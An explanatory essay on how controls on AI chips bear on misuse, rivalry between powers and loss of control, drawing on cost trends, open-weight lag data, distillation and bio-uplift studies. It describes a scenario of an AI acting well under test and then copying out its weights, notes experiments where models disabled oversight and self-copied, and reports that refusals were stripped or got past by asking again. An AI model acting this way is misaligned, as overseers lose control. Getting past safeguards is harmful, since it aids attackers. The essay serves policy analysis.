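# Matching controls on computing power to misuse, great-power and loss-of-control risks

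## What can controls on computing power aim to achieve?

Controls on computing power are rules that limit who may buy, own or use the specialised chips on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are those of the United States, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), the US government tightened the rules in 2023, extended them in April 2025 to the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold for the Chinese market, and loosened them in part later that year. The US and several allies also restrict exports of the machines that make such chips. Some supporters of these measures want to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists, some want to stay ahead of a rival power, and some want to prevent people from losing control of advanced AI. A rule that serves one of these aims well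 may do very little for another.

Governments have not always been clear about the purpose of their controls. Helen Toner, interim executive director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, described how the American justification changed in a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. American officials first cited China's military uses of AI and its human rights abuses to justify the chip controls. Observers soon objected that drones carry small onboard chips and that image recognition does not need a giant data centre. Officials then cited China's ability to build very advanced AI, which Toner considers the most sensible of these aims. Later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, equated winning with market share in chips, which made selling chips to China a sign of success.

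### What the chips do, and why governments can control them

An AI chip is a processor built to do vast amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and engineers rate chips by how many FLOPs they perform per second. People in the field call the computing power used for AI "compute".

Training creates a model, which is a network of numbers called weights. The chips process huge quantities of text, images or other data and adjust the weights to reduce the model's errors. The total FLOP this takes is the training compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. At 30 per cent of its rated speed, one Nvidia H100, a chip that cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022, would take roughly 2,100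 years to do that many operations, and ten thousand of them would take about eleven weeks.

Producing one answer with a finished model (inference) takes far less compute than training it. But popular models serve millions of users, and Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that most AI compute already went to running models. The compute used to run a model also affects the quality of its answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in ability come increasingly from refinements after the initial training and from letting a model do more computation before it answers.

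Training a leading model takes a large data centre, while running one copy of it takes only a small part of one. A model's weights are a file. Some developers publish theirs, creating open-weight models that anyone can download and run, and thieves might obtain the weights of others. Once an actor has the weights, chip controls can limit how many copies it runs but can do little to stop it from running a single copy.

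The main reason to control chips is that the other ingredients of AI are harder to control. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy and send at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, so a government can count them, measure their speed and stop a shipment. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, add that nobody can inconspicuously acquire or use the tens of thousands of chips needed to train an advanced system. Such controls also need not affect ordinary computing. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up only about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022.

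The last advantage is that few firms make AI chips. Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 66 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's figures for late 2025. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory they use, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print their finest features. A government with influence over two or three of these companies can affect an entire country's supply of chips.

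Physical goods such as chips are easier to control than files, but controls can affect the supply of chips without cutting it off. Epoch AI estimates that, by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Huawei also builds its own AI chips through a separate manufacturing chain.

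### Three risks

The first risk is misuse, meaning that people deliberately use AI to cause serious harm. For example, a group of four or five people might want to release a dangerous virus. One of them has some laboratory training, but they have no institution behind them and nobody to ask when a step fails. A capable model could give them that help. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. They also report that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It is uncertain how much this raises the real danger. The group would still need equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Earlier studies comparing people who had AI help with people who had only the internet found little or no effect, but a more recent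 one found a substantial effect. Chip policy has to take into account that the group would need very little compute, since one copy of a good enough model would be sufficient.

The second risk is that a rival state gains military superiority. In a naval crisis, for example, one side's AI systems might combine sensor reports, propose a response and direct drones before the other side's staff has agreed on what it is looking at. Toner, in the interview with 80,000 Hours, describes this contest using the military term "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). The side that completes the loop faster acts while its opponent is still reacting to the previous move. How fast an AI system needs to be therefore depends on how fast the other side's is.

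The third scenario does not require anyone to intend harm. A company gives an advanced AI system free use of its data centres to conduct AI research. Training has left the system with a goal slightly different from the one its developers intended. It behaves well whenever it detects a test, and by the time staff notice the problem, it has copied its weights to outside servers, so shutting down the original no longer stops it. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for cases like this, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They list three conditions for it: a system has the ability to undermine control, tends to use that ability, and is deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity. Parts of this scenario have occurred in experiments. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight, and in at least one study a model copied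 what the experimenters had presented as its own weights to a new server. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that no existing system could carry out the whole scenario. Experts disagree widely about whether any future system will.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models. It introduces a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most capable models that exist at a given time. A fixed-capability target concerns one particular ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox or hack a power grid.

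Developers spend more and more on compute to build each new best model, while the cost of training a model to match any given older one falls. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attribute this fall to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. An inspector who looks only for the largest data centres will therefore keep finding the developers of the most advanced models, but after a few years will miss most of the people who can reproduce an ability that once required a world-class cluster.

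Toner explains the difficulty with an altered history of the atomic bomb, in which progress in nuclear engineering kept reducing how much uranium a small weapon needed and how enriched it had to be. At first governments could watch the large stocks and the enrichment plants, as they do now. Later they would have to watch smaller and smaller holdings, until anyone with a big enough plot of land came under scrutiny, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become more invasive and less effective every year. Although nuclear technology did not develop this way, in her view AI does, since a task that demands a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She concludes that society should use that time to build defences instead of trying to deny access indefinitely, an approach that raises its own questions about terrorism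 and crime.

A year earlier, Sastry and colleagues had made a more hopeful comparison, between training a model and enriching uranium. Both are slow, expensive steps that need special equipment, and inspectors have kept nuclear proliferation low by accounting for materials and watching enrichment plants. The two analogies are compatible, since one describes the process at a single moment and the other describes how it changes over time. Sastry and colleagues also recognized the problem of change over time, writing that how much falling costs harm compute governance depends on whether relative or absolute capabilities matter more. Both analogies leave out that people can copy a trained model as fast as any other file, whereas enriched uranium stays scarce after it is made. This makes the fixed-capability problem even harder.

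Toner's terms need to be slightly more precise before they can be used to sort policies. A *fixed-capability goal* is to keep some or all actors from having a particular dangerous ability, however far the frontier has moved. A *frontier-relative goal* is to preserve or change the gap between one actor and either the frontier or a rival. The second definition is narrower than hers. Her examples of frontier targets include learning how fast the field is advancing, reducing the number of players who can build the biggest clusters, and verifying agreements between the US and China. These all focus on the same large data centres, but they leave open whether a government wants the leader to be further ahead or merely slower.

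### Three quantities that debate often merges

Arguments about chip controls tend to mix up three things: how many people and groups can reach a given capability, how far the leader is ahead of the next contender, and how advanced the leader is. Suppose that, on an invented scale, a model needs a score of 50 to guide a novice through making a pathogen, the best American model scores 100, and the best Chinese model scores 80. The first quantity is the number of people and groups who can get a model scoring 50 or more, the second is the 20-point gap between the American and Chinese models, and the third is the American model's score of 100.

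Each of them can change without the others. If a company publishes the weights of a model that scores 60, many more people pass the pathogen threshold, while the gap and the frontier stay the same. If an embargo holds China at 80 while American firms advance to 120, the gap doubles and the frontier rises, but the people who downloaded the 60-point model still have it. If the two governments agree to stop where they are, the gap remains 20 and the frontier remains 100, but the number of groups able to reach 50 keeps growing as costs fall. Someone who says that a policy "slows AI proliferation" or "keeps us ahead" may have only one of these effects in mind.

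The third quantity has recently become a political goal in its own right. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a jurisdiction. This goal does not fit neatly on either side of the usual division. It is defined by a level of capability, as a fixed-capability goal is, and it applies to everyone in the jurisdiction, including the leader. But it first restrains developers at the frontier, who need the largest clusters and are therefore the easiest to find.

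### The usual assignment of risks to goals

Most discussion places misuse under the fixed-capability goal and the other two risks under frontier-relative goals. A terrorist needs a model that passes some threshold and does not care who has a better one, whereas a general cares very much. If the most capable systems are also the most likely to escape correction, then safety would seem to depend on who builds them and how much time their lead gives them to take precautions. On this view, chip controls suit great-power competition and loss of control fairly well, but suit terrorism badly.

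This claim still needs testing, and all three placements are uncertain. Misuse may depend partly on the gap, if defenders with better models can find the software flaw or design the vaccine before attackers strike. Toner grants that this can work to some extent in some cases. Military competition may depend partly on fixed levels, since a state whose AI can shut down an enemy's power grid has that ability even if it trails in AI, and the enemy must take it into account.

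Loss of control is the least settled of the three risks. Toner says explicitly that her argument about misuse does not cover it, so her distinction gives no reason to classify it as a frontier risk. The laboratory with the most advanced system will probably meet the danger first, and a comfortable lead might let it slow down. But a system able to evade correction would be dangerous whether or not its developer was in the lead, and a wider lead does not make the leader's own systems less capable.

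## Why does a fixed capability get cheaper while a lead can last?

When chips or algorithms improve, a small laboratory can train a model that only a large laboratory could have trained before, but the large laboratory can use the same improvement to train an even better one. Pilz and colleagues set out this reasoning in a short formal model, which also helps show where the reasoning fails.

### One improvement, two effects

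The model starts with investment, i, the money a developer spends on training compute. Hardware turns this money into a number of operations, b, and algorithms turn the operations into performance, p. Performance here means something one can measure directly, such as how accurately a language model predicts the next word of an unfamiliar text. If f_h stands for the efficiency of the hardware and f_a for that of the algorithms, then b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), which together give

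p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power per dollar of machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Multiplied together, these gains cut the cost of achieving the same result by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

Suppose a developer spends $10 million this year to reach a certain level of performance. Next year the same $10 million buys a higher level, which is the *performance effect*. Anyone who wants only the old level can then reach it for less than $10 million, which is the *access effect*. On a graph of performance against investment, both effects come from the same shift in the curve, which moves up at a fixed budget and left at a fixed performance target. Nobody can therefore have the performance effect without the access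 effect unless they control who gets the improvement.

A model's performance rises smoothly with compute, but specific abilities may appear suddenly. Language models have gone from failing at three-digit addition to managing it after a small increase in compute. A group whose budget buys slightly more compute each year may therefore gain a dangerous ability suddenly.

### A worked example

Suppose a capability costs $100 million to create today, and that cost falls by a factor of three each year. A leader spends $100 million on each new model and a rival spends $1 million, and neither changes its budget.

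| Year | Cost of today's capability | Leader's budget, in today's terms | Rival's budget, in today's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million | $1 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million | $9 million |
| 4 | $1.2 million | $8.1 billion | $81 million |
| 6 | $0.14 million | $73 billion | $729 million |

The rival can afford the capability soon after the fourth year, and after six years a group with $140,000 can afford it too. By then the leader is training models that would have cost $73 billion at the start. The leader outspends the rival 100 to 1 in every row.

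The size of the lead that a constant spending ratio gives depends on how performance responds to compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of performance, the leader stays the same distance ahead. If each tenfold increase adds less than the one before, the gap shrinks even though the spending ratio stays the same.

The leader's lead in time equals the logarithm of the spending ratio divided by the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain. If the leader spends 100 times as much as a rival, its lead is 4.2 years when efficiency triples each year and two years when it rises tenfold. Faster progress therefore shortens the time before others can copy any particular model, but does not change the leader's advantage in compute.

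In practice, leaders have increased their budgets. Pilz and colleagues write that GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and that GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the largest cloud companies' capital spending is four times what it was when GPT-4 came out. Growing budgets widen the gap between the leaders and anyone who cannot match their spending, such as a university or a criminal group.

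### How fast costs have fallen

The threefold rate in the example is close to what older evidence suggests. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to about $5 in 2021, or nearly fourfold a year. The company Mosaic said in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price, which implies a fall of a little over threefold a year.

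For newer models, one can compare training compute at similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number. According to Epoch AI, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 126 and took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth as much. Because it also scored higher, at 133, this implies that the compute needed to match GPT-4 fell at least 2.8-fold a year. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further. A legal threshold written in FLOP would have to fall at a similar pace to keep covering models with the same capability.

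Comparing similarly scoring models from different companies can mislead about how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls, because the comparison reflects more than progress over time. In July 2025 the American company xAI released Grok 4, which scored 147, and about two weeks later Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model that scored 146. Epoch AI estimates that the Qwen model used about a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. Two weeks of progress is unlikely to explain that difference. Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and developers differ in how well they use their compute, what data they have and how hard they train for the benchmarks.

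The price of running a model has fallen too. Epoch AI found that the price per token (the small piece of text in which models read and write) for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, though the fall varied a good deal between tasks. More recent figures come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cost of running pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, cost $12.50 per task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. For another pair, released four months apart, the cost fell much less, from $15.17 to $6.12. These are list prices, which include the seller's margin.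 They don't measure the cost of training, but someone who downloads a model pays only to run it.

Price falls of around threefold or fourfold a year therefore look reasonable for planning, though some capabilities will fall in price much faster. At fourfold a year, the $100 million capability in the example would cost about $390,000 after four years, about a third of the figure in the table.

### How long the frontier stays exclusive

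For most people, the cost of training a model matters less than when someone will give them a trained one. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To judge significance, it randomly resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

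This test is lenient, since a model that is probably still behind can pass it. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Open models' scores trailed by 8 points on average. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap is about seven months of progress. The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading companies do not release all their best models.

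AISI looked only at hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer such simulations. Its tests in 2025 found lags of 6 to 10 months, which suggests that the gap was closing. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 to be level with a four-month-old model on hacking, and with a six-month-old one overall.

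The newest measurements do not show the gap closing further. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the successor GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven months in hacking. Open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. The tests differ too much to show a trend, but the lag was between four and eight months on nearly all of them.

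The best open-weight models still need expensive servers. In August 2025, Epoch AI worked out which models an individual could run at home on a single gaming chip. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, has 32 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for a model of about 40 billion weights if each weight is compressed to about half a byte and room is left for the text being processed. For the previous generation of chip, the limit was 28 billion. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the scores of the best models under these limits and another to the scores of the frontier models, then measured the average distance between the lines. The small models trailed by six to seven months on three sets of test questions and by about twelve months in a ranking based on users' preferences.

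The twelve-month figure is probably more accurate for practical work, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. Reasoning models also write long intermediate text, which takes up memory that the weights would otherwise use. Even so, home computers lagged the world's most advanced data centres by about a year.

Over three years, falling costs have made once-exclusive capabilities available on gaming chips, but no Chinese company has taken the lead. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

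The simple model predicts a lag longer than seven months. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that gave the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14 per cent. At that ratio of about 5 to 1, and with a threefold yearly gain, China should be about 18 months behind. Some of the difference may arise because the calculation assumes fixed budgets. If both countries also tripled their spending every year, China would reach any given American level within about nine months. National totals are also a poor guide to what one laboratory spends on one AI model. But followers also have ways to catch up that the simple model leaves out.

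### What breaks the pattern

Pilz and colleagues first assumed that everyone gets the same improvements, that more performance is always useful, and that an actor can use only models it trained itself. They then relaxed each assumption, and the results do not all favour the same side.

A lead disappears if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending a hundred times more on the problem today would improve accuracy very little. Followers keep getting cheaper access until they reach the same ceiling. No such ceiling is in sight for general-purpose AI, but particular tasks may have one. On those tasks, a defender could no longer rely on having a better model and would have to run more copies of an equally good one.

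A company can also keep its position after losing its technical advantage. It may have built its model into products that customers find hard to leave, or used early profits to grow so large that newcomers cannot match its costs. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Sytsma at RAND, an American research organisation, models how a temporary lead in AI could turn into economic dominance in this way. In direct contests, even a small technical edge can be very profitable, as it is for a trading firm whose software is slightly faster than everyone else's. A frontier-relative goal may therefore be worth pursuing even when the gap looks small on a benchmark.

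Secrecy changes the model, because the leader and the follower no longer share the same f_a. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Some leading companies also design their own chips and use them earlier and more cheaply than outside customers can. When a leader keeps an improvement secret, it gets the performance effect, but others get the access effect only after they rediscover the method, hire someone who knows it, or learn of it through a leak. Secrecy is therefore one of the few things that can both slow the spread of a capability and widen a lead, but it does not stop a group that already has a good enough model.

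When Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, the cost of getting that model fell at once from the price of a training run to the price of a download and a machine to run it on. A developer cannot take back released weights. AISI reports that users who have a model's weights can often remove its training to refuse harmful requests. It also reports getting past DeepSeek V4-Pro's few refusals by asking again. Theft lowers the thief's costs in the same way, though the thief may not share the weights.

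Large companies usually develop new abilities first, but there are exceptions. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Such specialised tools could matter for biological weapons. If a capability never needed a frontier cluster, governments get no early period in which few can afford it.

#### Distillation

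Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning to use as training data. This costs less than developing a model from scratch because the answers already contain much of what the stronger model's owner paid to discover. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run.

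The dispute is about doing it to a competitor without permission. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Just Security, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and used the grades as the reward signal in its own training, Moonshot concentrated on reasoning and using software tools, and MiniMax conducted over 13 million of the exchanges, mostly on coding and tool use. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed these requests with unrelated traffic to avoid detection.

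How much this helped is unclear. Just Security, which argues for sanctions against the companies, concedes that outsiders cannot easily measure the gain and that it probably varies with the copying laboratory's skill. It cites the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, as saying that distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come so close with far less compute. The number of exchanges shows that the companies thought the data worth having, but not how far behind they would be without it.

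Distillation matters for chip controls because it lets a follower get some of the benefit of compute it does not own. The leader's chips do the heavy computation, and the follower gets the results through an ordinary customer account. Each advance at the frontier also gives followers better answers to copy, so a leader that speeds up also speeds up its rivals to some extent. Distillation is probably less useful for overtaking, since a laboratory that catches up no longer has a better model to learn from. If so, it shortens a lead without ending it. Distillation also speeds the spread of dangerous abilities, because the original developer's safeguards may not carry over to the copy and several of the laboratories involved publish their weights.

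### When enforcement falls behind

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) describes how a regime that tries to deny a capability can fail even if nobody changes the rules. Each actor compares what the capability is worth to it with what it would cost to get. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth having. The regime is willing to tolerate some of them but must stop the rest. Each year there are more to stop, and the work may eventually exceed what the regime can sustain. The regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them.

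Adding some invented numbers to the earlier example shows how quickly the cost of enforcement can grow. Suppose that five organisations would pay $100 million for the capability, 200 would pay $1.2 million, and 2,000 would pay $140,000. The authorities accept the first five having it, and stopping each of the others costs $1 million a year. The annual cost is zero at first, $195 million after four years and nearly $2 billion after six. A regime with a budget of $500 million a year would stop everyone it meant to stop until some point between the fourth and sixth years, and then fail.

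Export controls and rules on renting chips raise the price of getting the capability. In Sytsma's analysis, this changes the decisions of actors for whom the capability was barely worthwhile, and it gains a limited amount of time. If costs fall threefold a year, for example, a control that doubles the price delays each buyer by about seven and a half months, and one that raises it tenfold delays each buyer by about two years. Repeating the delay requires multiplying the price again.

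Sytsma also suggests investing in enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. If the authorities in the example found a method whose cost only doubled when the number of targets grew tenfold, they would pay about $390 million in the sixth year and stay within their budget. Like Toner, Sytsma would use the time to build safeguards and defences, especially controls on the other things an actor needs to turn an AI capability into harm. Those inputs may remain scarce, and therefore possible to control, long after the models are widely available.

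This account is more persuasive about training than about copying. Falling training costs spread a capability gradually, but once a model's weights are released, everyone with suitable hardware can use it the same day. In October 2026, for example, according to Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Available measurements suggest that defenders with access to the best closed models have roughly half a year after a new hacking ability arrives before it appears in a model that anyone can download.

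## Can chip controls keep AI-enabled weapons from terrorists and criminals?

A terrorist group does not need to train an AI model. It can open an account with an AI company, download an open-weight model or steal a closed one. Keeping a dangerous ability from such groups therefore requires controls on finished models as well as chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case that governments can control both.

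### The case for denial

In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a similar group with AI help could do far worse, especially with a pathogen, because a small release can grow into a pandemic. They also expect attackers to keep the advantage, since developing a cure takes longer than spreading a disease. Operators of power grids and water plants often leave software flaws unrepaired for years, because the machines cannot be shut down or because the company that wrote the software has closed. If defenders cannot catch up, governments have to keep attackers from gaining the ability to carry out such attacks.

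The first of the proposal's three layers would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips and their recipient, and even trusted buyers would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, and officials would confirm that owners had disposed of chips they declared obsolete. The chips could also help with enforcement. A chip can determine which country it is in by timing signals from several known landmarks, and its built-in software could shut it down if it crosses a border without permission.

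The second layer protects model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to secure them against well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but do not think companies can keep out the best foreign intelligence services without crippling their own research. They also want countries to agree never to publish the weights of a model with the abilities of an expert virologist. The third layer safeguards the models that the public can use by training them to refuse dangerous requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and checking customers' identities so that genuine virologists can still get help.

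Hendrycks and colleagues justify the comparison with uranium by citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. They conclude that export controls substantially limit what terrorists can do. The correlation means that larger training runs tend to produce better models. It does not follow that controls will keep a particular ability from terrorists, who need only a model that is good enough, because the compute needed to train such a model falls by a factor of about three each year.

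Tracking chips makes more sense as a way to enforce the ban on publishing. As long as training a model with an expert virologist's skills takes thousands of chips, only a few companies in a few countries can do it, and a government that knows where the chips are knows which companies the ban must cover. Rival powers might cooperate on this. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons, because neither country stood to gain from their theft. But the ban gets harder to enforce as training gets cheaper and more developers can publish, and it fails if even one of them does.

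### Eight chips in a basement

Toner agrees that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that a single success could kill thousands or even millions. But she disagrees that strictly and indefinitely denying access is the only answer. She thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight AI chips in a basement, though they can realistically limit who builds a cluster of hundreds of thousands.

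Toner's alternative relies on the delay between an ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to everyone else, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, plan for recovery from large cyberattacks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines that work against many viruses at once. She offers these as illustrations and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

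To lengthen the buffer, she suggests that companies keep their most advanced models private for a while and that researchers get better at predicting which dangerous abilities are coming. In 2025 she thought it was already clear that models would soon help novices create known pathogens, so the time to prepare had begun.

Toner acknowledges that this might not work. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Power companies might be too slow to change. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, amid economic and political turmoil, she is pessimistic about society's chances.

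The two sides are closer than they first appear. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and say it gives society time to become more resilient. Toner supports limited measures to delay the spread of dangerous abilities. She also finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to hold back open releases by a year or two, and worry at least as much about AI systems taking over as about terrorists. The two sides still disagree about how much delay is achievable and how intrusive the measures may become.

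Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect efforts to deny access to AI to become more intrusive. They consider chip export controls modest, and defensible for a country that wants to keep its lead, but far less effective at keeping dangerous abilities from the public. To do that, a government would also have to restrict open-weight models, then customers' access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They add that one breakthrough in cheap training could undo all these restrictions, and that the damage would be greater in a society that had relied on them alone.

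Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that resilience requires legislators, several agencies and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to act, and that the US government has a poor record of organising such efforts. This weakness applies to Toner's position as well. Time is also short, because open-weight models trail the frontier by roughly four to eight months. That is long enough to repair a browser, but not to develop a new vaccine or replace the control software of a water system. Defenders against biological attacks may have longer, depending on how much an attacker needs besides a model.

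### What AI adds to biological skill

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the trials that have measured how much models help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In 2024, a comparison of 15 teams, some with a language model and the internet and some with the internet alone, found no significant difference. A trial that Anthropic ran with 30 experts that year also found none. By 2025 the results were mixed. One controlled trial found that people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, while a laboratory study with eight participants found no benefit from a Claude model.

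The best evidence about practical work comes from a larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone worked alone, without instruction, on five tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus.

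Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) finished the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The true success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. But the AI group got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though their data are also compatible with no benefit. Models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

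The effect was much larger for work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer-based problems from eight test sets, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use several models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four test sets that had expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

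AISI's work on biology falls somewhere between the two. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet.

The difference between on-screen and laboratory results suggests that models now supply much of the knowledge an attacker would need, but not the hands-on skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, also identifies skill as the usual barrier for untrained people.

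It is hard to know how long this barrier will last. Hong and colleagues gave participants a laboratory and materials, which terrorists would have to obtain. But the participants also had only eight weeks, worked alone, and used models that are now well over a year old and far weaker than today's best. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so part of the barrier was that people did not know how to use the models well. Systems that need less direction would remove that part.

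AI mostly saves trained biologists time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than entirely new abilities, while experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested AI agents against PhD biologists with coding experience on computer-based parts of laboratory work. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but did less consistently well on tasks that required creativity.

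Far fewer people have this training than could follow a chatbot's advice, but they already have the practical skill that the novices needed and lacked. A state programme or a well-funded group trying to create something new might also want the best model available, so delaying frontier models could matter more to them than to a novice copying a known pathogen.

### How much compute a biological attacker needs

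An attacker who wants advice needs only enough chips to run one copy of a suitable model. Models that fit on a single gaming chip trail the frontier by roughly six months to a year. If the same lag holds for biology, people can now run models at home that are close in ability to those used in these trials.

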